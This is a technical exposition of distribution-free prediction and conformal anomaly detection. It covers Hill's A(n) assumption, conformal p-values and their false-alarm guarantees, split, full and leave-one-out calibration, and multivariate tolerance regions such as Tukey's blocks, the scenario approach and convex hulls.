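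In both examples, knowledge of the distribution makes the observed values informative. Coolen therefore calls A(n) a "post-data assumption" and considers it suitable for people who know hardly anything beyond the data, or who prefer not to use what else they know. Coolen also quotes Hill's bolder claim that A(n) arguably "constitutes the fundamental solution to the problem of induction".

The idea predates Hill's 1968 paper. *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference* (Hill, 1989) traces it to R. A. Fisher, who in 1939 and 1948 suggested keeping the probabilities that were valid before the data arrived and applying them to the observed values. In 1963 Arthur Dempster stated the argument precisely and wrote that it did not appear to have a Bayesian interpretation, meaning one that starts from a prior distribution and updates it on the data. Hill set out to supply one, but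 if ties have probability 0, no ordinary exchangeable distribution satisfies A(n) exactly, for any n.

The case n = 1 shows why. Suppose two exchangeable scores never tie, and the second is above the first with probability 1/2, whatever the value of the first. Rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, keeping their order. The first score's value is independent of whether it is the higher or the lower of the two, so its average is the same in both cases. By exchangeability, its average when it is the higher equals the average of the higher score in a pair, and its average when it is the lower equals the average of the lower score. Those two averages would have to be equal, which is impossible because one score is always above the other. Hill proved that A(n) implies A(k) for every smaller k, so ruling out A(1) also rules out A(n) for every larger n.

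"Ordinary" here means countably additive: the probabilities of non-overlapping events must add up to the probability that one of them occurs, even if the events form an infinite list. In *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference*, Lane and Sudderth (1978) required this only for finite lists. They proved that finitely additive exchangeable distributions with Hill's property exist for every n. According to Hill, they also showed that no set of bets guarantees a loss for someone using A(n).

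Hill's example for n = 1 shows how this avoids the obstacle. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its centre is equally likely to be anywhere on an infinite line. Given a first score x, the second follows a bell curve centred on x, so it is higher with probability 1/2. No countably additive distribution can spread the centre evenly, because the probabilities of infinitely many intervals of equal length would add up to either 0 or infinity. A finitely additive one can give every finite interval probability 0 and the whole line probability 1. Both scores then lie beyond any given limit with probability 1. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between them is 0, although one is always higher.

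Finite additivity can have counterintuitive consequences. Suppose two positive whole numbers are drawn independently, with every number equally likely. Whatever the first is, only finitely many numbers are smaller, so the second is larger with probability 1. The same reasoning, starting from the second number, shows that the first is larger with probability 1. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can still use A(n) as an approximation, as Hill recommended in 1968.

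Hill considers A(n) exactly right when a geologist ranks rocks by which scratches which and no two are equally hard. The test shows only the order of the rocks, so there are no values from which to learn anything about the next one. If an operator saw only the ranks of the reference scores, the correct probability would likewise be 1 in 1,000 both before and after seeing them.

*Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2026) uses A(n) in Bayesian-style statistics to express uncertainty without choosing a prior distribution. The method takes data between 0 and 1, picks one of the gaps, each being equally likely, and places a simulated observation at random within it. It then adds the observation to the data and repeats the process many times. Running the whole simulation repeatedly gives a distribution for any quantity of interest, such as the mean. The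 method avoids Hill's obstacle because it has no joint distribution for the observed data and requires the simulated sequence to become exchangeable only in the limit.

Bissiri and colleagues compare this with the Bayesian bootstrap, which only repeats observed values and so gives probability 0 to a score above the highest of 999. Hill's model gives such a score probability 1/1,000 at the first step, and each simulated score above the original highest creates another gap there. The long-run share of scores above the original highest therefore varies between simulations, following the Beta(1, 999) distribution. This distribution earlier described how the share varies across reference sets, but here it describes uncertainty about the share for a single set. This conclusion requires assuming A(n) at every step, whereas the earlier derivation required only i.i.d. scores from a continuous distribution.

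### A reference set with one gross outlier

Hill tested the assumption on an extreme case. Suppose there are 100,000 adult male emperor penguins, and someone has weighed all but one. The heaviest weighs 1,000 pounds, and all the others weigh less than 100. Under A(n), the missing penguin has a 1 in 100,000 probability of weighing more than 1,000 pounds, the same as its probability of taking any other rank. Most people would object that no penguin weighs anything like 1,000 pounds. Hill replies that the data already include one that does, so there may well be another.

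The same problem can arise in a monitor. Suppose 998 of its reference scores lie between 0 and 100, and one is 1,000,000. Under A(n), the next ordinary input has a probability of 1 in 1,000 of scoring above 1,000,000, and the same probability of landing in the gap just below it. This is reasonable if the operator doesn't know what caused the outlier. By Laplace's rule, one outlier in 999 scores gives a probability of 2/1,001 that the next input will produce another. If a second outlier is equally likely to be higher or lower than the first, the probability of an exceedance is 1/1,001.

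The probability of an exceedance changes if the operator knows what caused the outlier. Suppose a corrupted file produced it, and the system now rejects corrupted files. New inputs are then no longer exchangeable with that reference point, and the probability may be close to 0. Hill also accepts that knowledge can undermine A(n). For example, someone who knew the exact average weight of all 100,000 penguins could calculate the missing weight.

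A(n) is less convincing for small samples. Hill cites an encyclopedia that gives 90 pounds as the upper end of the emperor penguin's weight. After weighing a single penguin at 89 pounds, few people would bet at even odds that the next will be heavier, yet under A(1) the probability is one half. Since A(n) for a large n implies A(1), anyone who accepts it for the full population seems committed to those odds. Hill's explanation is that A(n) is only approximately right for large n, and that small errors may build up into large ones when A(1) is derived from it.

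The outlier makes the alarm nearly useless, whatever the probability of a false alarm, because a strange input with a score of 5,000 would not set it off. Deleting the outlier lowers the threshold to the next-highest score, which a new ordinary input exceeds with marginal probability 2 in 1,000. If an operator deletes the highest score only when it looks absurd, the marginal false-alarm probability is therefore between 1 and 2 in 1,000.

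### Paying for a conditional guarantee

An operator who always uses the highest reference score as the threshold can get a conditional guarantee from the Beta distribution. Bates and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for every threshold at once, so that the user need not choose one in advance. They start from the conformal p-value, which is one plus the number of reference scores at least as high as the new score, all divided by N + 1. An exceedance has the lowest possible p-value, 1/(N + 1).

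Averaged over reference sets, the probability that an ordinary input has a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5 per cent. That probability can be higher for a particular reference set, so Bates and colleagues replace each p-value with a larger one to make the guarantee conditional on the reference set.

1. The user chooses δ, the share of reference sets for which the guarantee may fail, for example 10 per cent.
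2. For each rank i, the method sets a limit bᵢ on the true proportion of ordinary inputs that score above the i-th highest reference score. It chooses the limits so that all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For continuous i.i.d. scores, these proportions behave like N random numbers between 0 and 1 arranged in order, so the limits do not depend on the distribution of the scores.
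3. It replaces the p-value i/(N + 1) with bᵢ.

The adjusted values are called calibration-conditional p-values, after the calibration set, which is the set of reference points held out for comparison. With 1,000 reference points and δ = 0.1, one version of the method raises the lowest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. If the operator had chosen the highest score as the threshold in advance, raising the lowest p-value to 0.0023 would have been enough for 90 per cent confidence. The rest of the increase is needed because the operator may use any threshold.

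The adjustment reduces sensitivity, the proportion of strange inputs that the alarm catches. An operator with 999 reference points who requires an adjusted p-value of 0.001 or less would never get an alarm, however strange the input. A score above every reference score could meet that threshold only with about 4,600 reference points or more. A 5 per cent alarm still works, but with 1,000 reference points it flags only scores above the 33rd-highest instead of the 50th-highest. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve and strange ones follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations, this lowers the share of strange inputs caught from about 64 to about 56 per cent.

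Even a guarantee for one reference set is an average over all kinds of ordinary input. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with an advertised error rate of 5 per cent that is wrong for 10 per cent of men and no women. If a tenth of a camera's ordinary pictures are taken at night and these cause all the false alarms, an overall rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1 in 100 at night.

Vovk's remedy is to compare each input only with reference points of the same category, which gives a separate marginal guarantee for each category. This makes N smaller. If 99 of the 999 reference pictures were taken at night, an ordinary night picture exceeds all 99 with probability 1 in 100. The categories also cannot be narrowed to single inputs. Vovk proves that, when every exact input has zero probability of recurring, numerical prediction intervals with a guarantee for every individual input would usually have to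 be infinitely long.

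## Turning a learned score into an alarm

For the guarantees so far, we took the 999 reference scores as given. In practice, we usually have to build the score by fitting a model to ordinary data, and a mistake in doing so can raise the false-alarm probability from 0.001 to 1.

### From an input to a number

Scores for images, sentences and recordings are usually computed from a network's features. Inputs with similar content tend to have similar features, so an input whose features lie far from those of every training point is probably unusual. A common score is the distance to the nearest training point. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) instead averages the distances to the k nearest training points, so that a single stray neighbour matters less. It uses streams of readings, such as a server's processor load, treating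 each window of recent readings as one point.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the training average, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. For features x, average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, it is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the two features rarely move in opposite directions.

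Reconstruction error is the difference between an input and the copy a model rebuilds after compressing that input to a few numbers. It can serve as a score because a model trained only on ordinary inputs usually rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly. For signals over time, forecast error can serve as the score instead. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts from large pre-trained models without training them further. Likelihood scores, such as surprisal, come from a model that assigns a probability density to every input.

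These scores have no natural scale. For example, a Mahalanobis distance of 12 is typical with 144 features but extremely unusual with two. Ranks solve this problem because they have the same meaning for every score.

### The conformal p-value

Written as a formula, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new score) / (N + 1).

The alarm flags the input if p is at most ε, a limit the operator chooses. If 19 of 999 reference scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 20/1,000 = 0.02, and an alarm with ε = 0.05 goes off. An ordinary input has a p-value of at most k/(N + 1) only if it ranks among the k highest of the N + 1 scores, so it sets off the alarm with probability at most ε. Without ties, the exact probability is ε rounded down to a multiple of 1/(N + 1). With N = 999, setting ε to 0.0255 has the same effect as setting it to 0.025.

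The strictest rule of this kind flags an input only if it exceeds every reference point, which corresponds to ε = 1/(N + 1). With a smaller ε, the alarm can never go off. The 1 in the p-value's numerator counts the new point itself. Without it, any input that exceeded every reference point would have a p-value of 0, even though 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs does so when N = 999.

Some authors flag an input only if p is strictly less than ε. With 999 reference points and ε = 0.001, this alarm never goes off, because the smallest possible p is exactly 0.001. One more reference point fixes this, since 1/1,001 is below 0.001.

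### The score must treat all N + 1 points alike

The symmetry proof requires exchangeable scores, which exchangeable points alone do not guarantee. The scoring procedure must also treat the reference points and the new point alike, so that swapping the new point with a reference point swaps their scores and leaves the other scores unchanged. A function fixed before any of these points were collected meets this condition, as does one fitted to all N + 1 points without regard to their order. A function fitted only to the N reference points usually does not.

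The nearest-neighbour score is an extreme example of this problem. Suppose an operator measures the distance from each training point to the nearest point in the training set. Each training point is its own nearest neighbour, so all 999 reference scores are 0. A new input is almost never an exact copy of a training point, so its score is almost always higher than all of them, whether the input is ordinary or strange. Ishimtsev and colleagues avoid this by excluding each point from its own neighbours.

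The same mistake is harder to spot when the score comes from a trained model. A network that has partly memorised its training images reconstructs them with less error than new images of the same kind. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier detectors for ranking new inputs against the data used to train the model. In the paper's tests on server logs, two such detectors flagged ordinary inputs much more often than the target rate, while a method with separate reference data kept to the target on average. On earthquake records, the older detectors also kept to it. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because the methods also used different scores.

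Suppose an operator scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance, using 500 features that follow bell curves, and estimates μ and Σ from the same 999 points that serve as the reference set. The squared distances of these points average about 500, and the highest is around 570. New ordinary inputs average about 1,005, because the estimates were fitted to the 999 points and not to the new ones, so practically every ordinary input would set off the alarm.

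With at least as many dimensions as training points, even a score that only measures position along one direction can fail if someone chooses the direction after seeing the new input. For example, suppose two training points and a new point in a plane do not lie on one line. Along the direction perpendicular to the line through the training points, both training points have the same position and the new point lies beyond them. Similarly, with 999 training points and one new point in 999 or more dimensions, there is almost always a direction along which all the training points sit at 0 and the new point sits at 1. Many networks have layers with that many features.

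Every ordinary input has a direction along which it lies further out than all the training data, and each training point has one along which it lies further out than the other 999 points. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't show that a new input is unusual. If the direction had been fixed in advance, an ordinary input would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of lying beyond every training point. Another fair test is to search for the best direction separately for each of the 1,000 points, then compare how far out each point lies along its own direction.

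### Holding out a calibration set

The most common repair, split conformal, keeps the data for fitting the score apart from the data for comparison.

1. The operator divides the ordinary data at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. The operator fits the score on the training set and then freezes it.
3. The frozen score rates every calibration point and the new input, and the p-value compares them. N is now the number of calibration points.

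The marginal guarantee holds however poor the model is, because the frozen score does not depend on the calibration points or the new input. If the data are i.i.d., the conditional guarantees from the Beta distribution also hold. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the symmetry condition holds trivially here, since it concerns only how the score treats calibration and test points.

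The training set doesn't have to come from the same source as the calibration pictures. An operator can take a network that another company trained on web images and calibrate it with 999 pictures from their own camera. But the calibration pictures must not influence any choice about the score, including which layer to use or how many neighbours to count.

This repair leaves less data for both fitting and comparison. An operator with 999 ordinary inputs might use 500 for fitting and 499 for comparison, which raises the lowest possible p-value from 1/1,000 to 1/500. The score may be worse, because the model learns from fewer examples. The result also depends on the random split, and Lee, Popov and Ren (2025) warn in *Full conformal novelty detection* that someone could exploit this by trying several splits and keeping the one with the most convenient alarms.

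### Refitting with the new point included

Full conformal uses all the data both for fitting and for comparison.

1. The operator adds the new input to the 999 ordinary ones.
2. The operator fits the score to all 1,000 points, with a method that ignores their order.
3. The p-value compares the new input's score with the other 999.

All 1,000 points have now influenced the score in the same way, so the marginal guarantee holds with N = 999. But the score changes with every new input, so the Beta distribution no longer describes the false-alarm rate of a particular reference set.

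The main drawback is computation, since each new input requires a new fit. A system that receives 100,000 inputs a day would need 100,000 fits a day, which is infeasible for a large neural network. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and Matela (2025) say in *online-cp* that full conformal prediction offers the strongest guarantees but has been largely absent from open-source software because of the computation it requires.

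Including the new input in the fit can also hide it. A flexible enough model memorises a strange input along with the ordinary ones and reconstructs all of them perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance fails in a similar way when there are more features than points. Σ⁻¹ then does not exist, and if a generalised inverse is used instead, all 1,000 points almost always lie at the same distance from their average, so every p-value is 1. Full conformal removes the excess false alarms in this case, but it never flags any input.

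When new inputs arrive in batches, one fit can serve the whole batch. Lee, Popov and Ren offer this as one version of their method, which they used to detect malicious prompts to language models, with harmless prompts as the reference set. Another batch method, AdaDetect, splits the ordinary data into training and calibration points. It mixes the calibration points with the new inputs and trains a classifier to tell the training points from the mixture. The classifier is not given labels showing which points in the mixture are new, so it treats them all alike. Ordinary points are common on both sides, so the mixture differs from the training data mainly in its strange inputs. According to *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023), this improves detection significantly, because the score adapts to the strange inputs in the batch.

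*Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) unifies split conformal, AdaDetect and a full conformal method under a condition it calls joint symmetry. Each method scores every point with a single function that does not depend on which points are calibration points and which are ordinary new ones.

### Leave-one-out and cross-validation

Leave-one-out methods avoid refitting for each new input. The operator fits 999 models in advance, each omitting a different one of the 999 ordinary inputs. Each model then scores the new input and the ordinary input it omitted. To get the p-value, the operator counts the models that score the omitted input at least as high as the new one, adds one, and divides by 1,000. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) define this and several related methods for anomaly detection in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*.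 They describe the p-values as approximations without a finite-sample proof, because the new input takes no part in the fitting.

For the strictest alarm, however, the symmetry argument does give a proof. The proof compares every pair among the 1,000 points, scoring both points with a model fitted to the other 998. The new input's 999 comparisons are exactly the ones above. At most one point can outscore all the others, since two such points would each have to outscore the other. If the fitting ignores the order of the data, every point is equally likely to outscore all the others, so an ordinary new input does so with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

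The guarantee is weaker for less strict alarms. Counting matches in the same way shows that an ordinary input has a p-value of 0.05 or less with probability at most 99 in 1,000, rather than 50 in 1,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues also use a tournament argument for cross-validated predictions, which gives a similar factor of 2.

Ten-fold cross-validation needs only ten models, each trained without a tenth of the data. Points in the same fold are never compared with each other, so every point in a fold can score higher than all the points it is compared with. The new input counts as part of an eleventh fold, so for i.i.d. data the argument proves only that the strictest alarm's false-alarm probability is at most about 1 in 11. The true probability is usually much lower, but an operator who needs a proven limit of 1 in 1,000 cannot rely on this method.

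One variant of leave-one-out reduces computation by scoring the new input only once, with a model fitted to all 999 points. It has no guarantee in general, because the new input and the reference points get their scores from different models. It works if the model is stable, meaning that omitting one point hardly changes the scores.

With nearest-neighbour distances, this variant keeps the false-alarm bound without any assumption about stability. Under full conformal, the new input could be the nearest neighbour of a reference point. Leaving it out can only increase the reference scores and so raise the new input's p-value. If the score uses a single nearest neighbour, the two p-values are identical, because a reference point whose nearest neighbour is the new input scores at least as high as the new input in both versions and so counts towards both p-values.

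For an operator with 999 ordinary inputs in total, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Models to fit | Lowest p-value | Proven limit on false alarms at that p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, with 499 points held out | 1 | 1/500 | 1 in 500 |
| Full conformal | 1 for each new input or batch | 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Leave-one-out, same model for both points | 999 | 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
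| Leave-one-out, final model for the new input | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | none in general |
| Ten-fold, same model for both points | 10 | 1/1,000 | about 1 in 11 |

Hennhöfer and Preisach tested such methods with three detectors on eight data sets, aiming for at most 10 per cent of alarms to be false on average. Only one result, from a bootstrap method, exceeded this limit by more than chance could explain. The method fits 100 models to random resamples of the data and scores each reference point with the models whose resamples omit it. On average, 18.9 per cent of alarms were false when a final model scored the new inputs, compared with 7.6 per cent when the same resampled models scored both points of each comparison. One would expect this difference from the equal-treatment condition, though it is a single case.

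### From ship routes to general software

Conformal alarms began with ship traffic, in Laxhammar and Falkman's *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010). A year later they used a nearest-neighbour score in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (2011). Their Conformal Anomaly Detector is a full conformal method that scores each route, including the new one, against all the others. It then computes a smoothed p-value:

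p = (number of scores above the new one + τ × number of scores equal to it) / (N + 1),

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the new score counts as equal to itself. With 999 earlier routes, an exceedance gets a p-value of τ/1,000. The detector flags a route if p is below ε, which happens to an ordinary route with probability exactly ε. This works even for ε = 0.0005, in which case chance decides whether an exceedance sets off the alarm.

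A ship may follow a normal route overall but make one odd manoeuvre, which a comparison of whole routes would average out. *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), also by Laxhammar and Falkman, therefore proposes moving a window along the route and scoring each stretch against similar stretches of other routes. The score uses the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around a point is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are, so a deviation of 50 metres may be unusual in a harbour, where routes lie close together, but normal at sea.

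A route's score is the highest factor of any of its stretches, so it never falls as the ship sails on. An unfinished route that sets off the alarm would also do so when complete. The detector can therefore check a ship repeatedly during its voyage without raising the probability of a false alarm above ε.

Laxhammar and Falkman also suggest that a person check only the flagged routes, and that the detector add all new routes to the reference set except confirmed anomalies. Adding every route would let in anomalies, while adding only the unflagged ones would bias the set towards routes with low scores. Checking every route by hand would defeat the purpose of the detector.

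Rescoring 1,000 routes for each new ship is slow. Laxhammar's chapter *Anomaly Detection* presents both the original method and a faster inductive version, which is split conformal. Most later detectors build on the inductive version, including Kaur, Jha and colleagues' *iDECODe* (2022), which applied it to images and audio.

The score in iDECODe is based on how a network responds to changes in its input. In one version, the network learns to identify which transformation, such as a rotation, was applied to a picture. It does this well for pictures like those in its training set and less well for unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as the score. An unfamiliar picture may happen to give a low error for one transformation, so iDECODe applies several, chosen at random, and adds up the errors.

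Kaur and colleagues satisfy the equal-treatment condition by drawing the same number of random transformations for every picture, independently and from the same distribution. If the new picture received five transformations and each calibration picture only one, nearly every new picture would have the highest total. They prove that, with their procedure and without ties, an ordinary picture's p-value is equally likely to take any of its possible values, so the false-alarm probability is at most ε.

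CADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, monitors sequences of events, such as entries in a server log. The sequences vary in length, and the timing of one event may depend on earlier ones. CADES first trains a neural network on half of the ordinary sequences to estimate how likely an event is at each moment. It then stretches time where the estimated likelihood is high and compresses it where it is low. If the estimates are right, the events in a rescaled ordinary sequence occur independently, at a constant average rate of one per unit of time, so the rescaled sequence is a standard Poisson process.

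Two scores measure how far a sequence departs from this. The first compares the event times with an even spread over the whole period. It is sensitive, for example, to a server that stops halfway, because all the events then fall in the first half. The second compares the gaps between events with the exponential distribution they should follow. If the network's estimates are poor, both scores become less informative, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds because the calibration sequences pass through the same network.

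A low score can be as suspicious as a high one. Random events form clusters and leave gaps, so if a faulty program writes to the log at exact intervals, the times are more even than chance would produce and the first score is unusually low. An alarm only for high scores would rank this sequence among the most ordinary. For each score, CADES therefore computes one p-value for high values and another for low values, and doubles the smaller of the two. It doubles the result again because it uses two scores, and flags the sequence if the smaller of the two final p-values is at most ε.

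The doubling arises because a sequence can now be extreme in four ways. With 999 calibration sequences, an ordinary sequence has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 of being extreme in any given way, and so at most 4 in 1,000 of being extreme in at least one. The lowest p-value that CADES can give is therefore 0.004, and an alarm with ε = 0.001 would need at least 3,999 calibration sequences. Zhang and colleagues also prove a conditional guarantee, which requires raising the p-values further or collecting more calibration data. Their data sets were too small to make this practical, so their experiments rely on the marginal guarantee.

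nonconform, a software package that Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) present in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, has no score of its own. The user supplies a detector, and the package adds the calibration, by split conformal, cross-validation, leave-one-out or the bootstrap. It can also calibrate a finished model on held-out data, and it offers the calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues. It converts all scores so that higher means more unusual. Getting this wrong would leave the false-alarm rate at 1 in 1,000, but the alarm would go off for the inputs that the detector considers least unusual.

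The package also partly enforces the equal-treatment condition. In nonconform's documentation, *Understanding Conformal Inference* lists detectors that the package blocks, including the popular COPOD and ECOD. Their scores for an input depend on the other inputs in the same batch. If such a detector scored the 999 calibration points together and the new input alone, the scores would not be comparable, even though the detector was not trained on the calibration points.

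One option in nonconform fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and reads the p-value off the curve, which allows values below 1/(N + 1). An operator with 999 calibration points could then set ε to 1 in 100,000. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that this method is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee. Below 1 in 1,000, the p-value depends on the tail of the curve, so it carries the same risk as a bell-curve threshold.

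## Lying outside the training data in many dimensions

Every alarm described so far reduces an input to one number before comparing it with the reference points. If the input keeps all d coordinates, there is no single order in which it could come last, so it can be unusual in more than one way. Suppose an engine monitor has recorded 999 pairs of temperature and pressure. A new reading may be hotter than all of them at an ordinary pressure, or it may combine an ordinary temperature with an ordinary pressure that were never recorded together.

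A new point can be defined as "beyond every training point" if it falls outside a region built around the training points, such as a box, a ball or a shape with many corners. How often an ordinary new point falls outside depends on how many training points determine the region.

### The leave-one-out lemma

Suppose a rule builds a region from any set of points, ignoring their order. We call one of N + 1 points exposed if it lies outside the region built from the other N. Suppose also that a new point is exchangeable with the N training points. According to the leave-one-out lemma, if at most k of any N + 1 points are exposed, the new point falls outside the region built from the training points with probability at most k/(N + 1).

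1. The new point falls outside the region exactly when it is exposed among all N + 1 points.
2. Because the points are exchangeable, each of them has the same probability p of being exposed.
3. The expected number of exposed points is therefore (N + 1)p. It cannot be more than k, so p is at most k/(N + 1).

The proof also shows that the exact probability is the expected number of exposed points divided by N + 1. If each point has a single score and the region contains everything up to the highest training score, only the highest of the N + 1 points can be exposed, so k = 1 and the bound is the familiar 1/(N + 1).

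### Boxes, balls and support vectors

The bounding box of the training points runs from the lowest to the highest training value in each coordinate. A point lies outside the box of the others only if it has the single highest or single lowest value in some coordinate. Each coordinate has at most two such points, so with d coordinates there are at most k = 2d. With N = 999 training points and d = 10, an ordinary new point falls outthe box with probability at most 20/1,000, or 2 per cent. When d is 500 or more, the bound is at least 100 per cent, so it no longer limits the probability.

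No better bound holds for every distribution. In 500 dimensions, there are exactly 1,000 positions with one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0. If 1,000 points fill these positions, one each and in random order, every point lies outside the box of the other 999. The probability is usually lower for real data. If no two points share a value in any coordinate, it is 0.2 per cent when all 500 coordinates are copies of one another, and 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, when they are independent.

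For the smallest ball that encloses the points, k = d + 1, because at most d + 1 of them are needed to determine it in d dimensions. In the plane, the smallest enclosing circle is determined by either two points at opposite ends of a diameter or three points around its edge. Removing any other point leaves the circle unchanged.

| Coordinates d | Box, upper bound | Box, exact if coordinates are independent | Ball, upper bound |
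|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 20% | 18% | 10.1% |
| 500 | 100% | 63% | 50.1% |

A one-class support vector machine draws a more flexible boundary around most of the training points. Only the support vectors, which lie on or outside the boundary, determine its shape. Removing any other point leaves the boundary unchanged, provided the penalty for leaving a point outside does not depend on the number of points. A point that would fall outside the boundary drawn around the others must therefore be a support vector. If samples of 1,000 points have 50 support vectors on average, a new point falls outside with probability at most 5 per cent.

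*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) uses the term "stable compression scheme" for a rule that selects some of the training points and would select the same ones if any of the others were removed. Support vector machines that separate two classes are an example. The paper proves that, for classes separable by a flat boundary in n dimensions, the error rate of a support vector machine after N examples is at most a constant times (n + log(1/δ))/N, with confidence 1 − δ. Whether this bound held had been an open question since 1974.

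### Tukey's blocks

Statisticians developed distribution-free regions in many dimensions in the 1940s. As *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* recounts, Abraham Wald extended Wilks's tolerance limits to several variables in 1943. John Tukey then allowed regions of any shape in *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions* (1947). His method uses N training points to cut the space into N + 1 blocks, each equally likely to contain the next point. The 999 engine readings would give 1,000 blocks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the next reading.

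1. Find the hottest reading. Everything hotter forms one block. Set that reading aside.
2. Find the coldest of the remaining 998 readings. Everything colder forms another block. Set that reading aside too.
3. Do the same with the highest and then the lowest pressure among the readings that are left, cutting only the space between the two temperature limits.

A new ordinary reading is hotter than all 999 with probability 1/1,000. Otherwise, it is exchangeable with the 998 readings left after the first cut, so it is colder than all of them with probability 1/999. It therefore lands in the cold block with probability 999/1,000 × 1/999 = 1/1,000. The same reasoning applies to every later cut, so the reading falls outside the central rectangle with probability exactly 4/1,000 if there are no ties. With ten coordinates, the probability is exactly 2 per cent, however the coordinates depend on one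 another.

For i.i.d. points from a continuous distribution, there is also a conditional guarantee. Vovk restates the classical result that if a region leaves out k of the N + 1 blocks, its false-alarm rate has a Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution, the same as for an alarm set at the k-th highest score. With k = 20 and N = 999, the rate is below 2.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The same limit applies to the full bounding box, which contains the central box that these cuts produce. Murphy (1948) published graphs of such limits in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, for up to 100 excluded blocks and 500 points.

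The drawback is that the user must choose the shape of the blocks before forming them. *Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (2008) instead determines the blocks from the data, using data depth, a measure of how central a point is. These blocks can therefore follow the shape of the data more closely than a box does.

### The scenario approach

Tukey's method fixes the number of excluded blocks in advance, but the number of support vectors is known only after fitting. The scenario approach, which began in optimisation, can handle this. *A priori data-driven robustness guarantees on strategic deviations from generalised Nash equilibria* (2023) uses the standard term "probability of violation" for the chance that a new case breaks a requirement that a decision was meant to satisfy. An example is the chance that next year's flood overtops a wall just high enough to hold back the worst flood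 on record.

Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, generalize the approach to any rule that selects some of the data points, such as the corners of a region or the support vectors of a classifier. Their main condition, which they call preference, is that removing unselected points never changes the selection. If the rule selects k of N i.i.d. points, then, with high confidence, the probability that adding a new point to those k changes the selection is not much more than k/N.

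Campi and Garatti's formula improves on the lemma by using the k observed in the data, with no upper limit set beforehand, but its bound is looser. If the operator knew in advance that k could not exceed 20, as for the box in ten dimensions, the false-alarm rate would be below 2.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the operator only observes that k = 20, the formula gives 3.6 per cent. For 50 support vectors among 999 points, it gives 7.3 per cent. Campi and Garatti point out that confidence can be raised greatly with little effect on the bound. In this last case, raising it from 95 to 99.9999 per cent increases the bound only to 9.8 per cent.

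The selected points must be enough to rebuild the region. In Campi and Garatti's example, the region includes everything up to the second-highest training value, but the rule selects only the highest. A new value between these two falls outside the region without changing the selection. The selection has size 1, but the true probability of falling outside is 2/(N + 1).

Campi and Garatti also prove a lower limit under two further conditions, one of which rules out repeated values. The probability of a change then lies in a band around k/N that narrows as N grows, so k/N can be used to estimate the probability itself as well as its upper limit.

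### The convex hull

The convex hull is the smallest region that contains the training points and every straight line between two of its own points. In the plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. A point lies outside the hull exactly when there is a direction in which it is further out than every training point, so lying outside the hull is the most literal version of "beyond every training point" in many dimensions. Unlike the other versions, it has no useful distribution-free bound on its probability.

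An exposed point is now one that forms a corner of the hull of all N + 1 points. The exact version of the lemma therefore becomes

P(new point outside the hull) = E[number of corners of the hull of N + 1 points] / (N + 1).

Bradley Efron published this identity in 1965, in terms of the hull's expected volume, for points spread evenly over a convex body. Buchta (2021), in *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices*, likewise explains it as two descriptions of one event, and extends it to several new points at once. *Efron type identities for stopping sets and Poisson hulls* (2026) gives a version for a random number of points. To handle repeated values, it counts a corner once for each point that falls on it and treats the corners as lying outside the hull.

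The expected number of corners varies greatly with the distribution, even in two dimensions. It is about 15 for 1,000 points spread evenly over a triangle, so a new point has a probability of about 1.5 per cent of falling outside the hull of 999 others. For points spread evenly over a disc, the probability is about 3.4 per cent. If the points lie on the circle around the disc, every point is a corner and the probability is 1. In one dimension the hull is the range, which has two corners, so the probability is again 2/(N + 1).

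### Is high-dimensional prediction always extrapolation?

Some authors define interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) noted that, by this definition, data with many intrinsic dimensions require extrapolation even when new points come from the training distribution. This happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its boundary.

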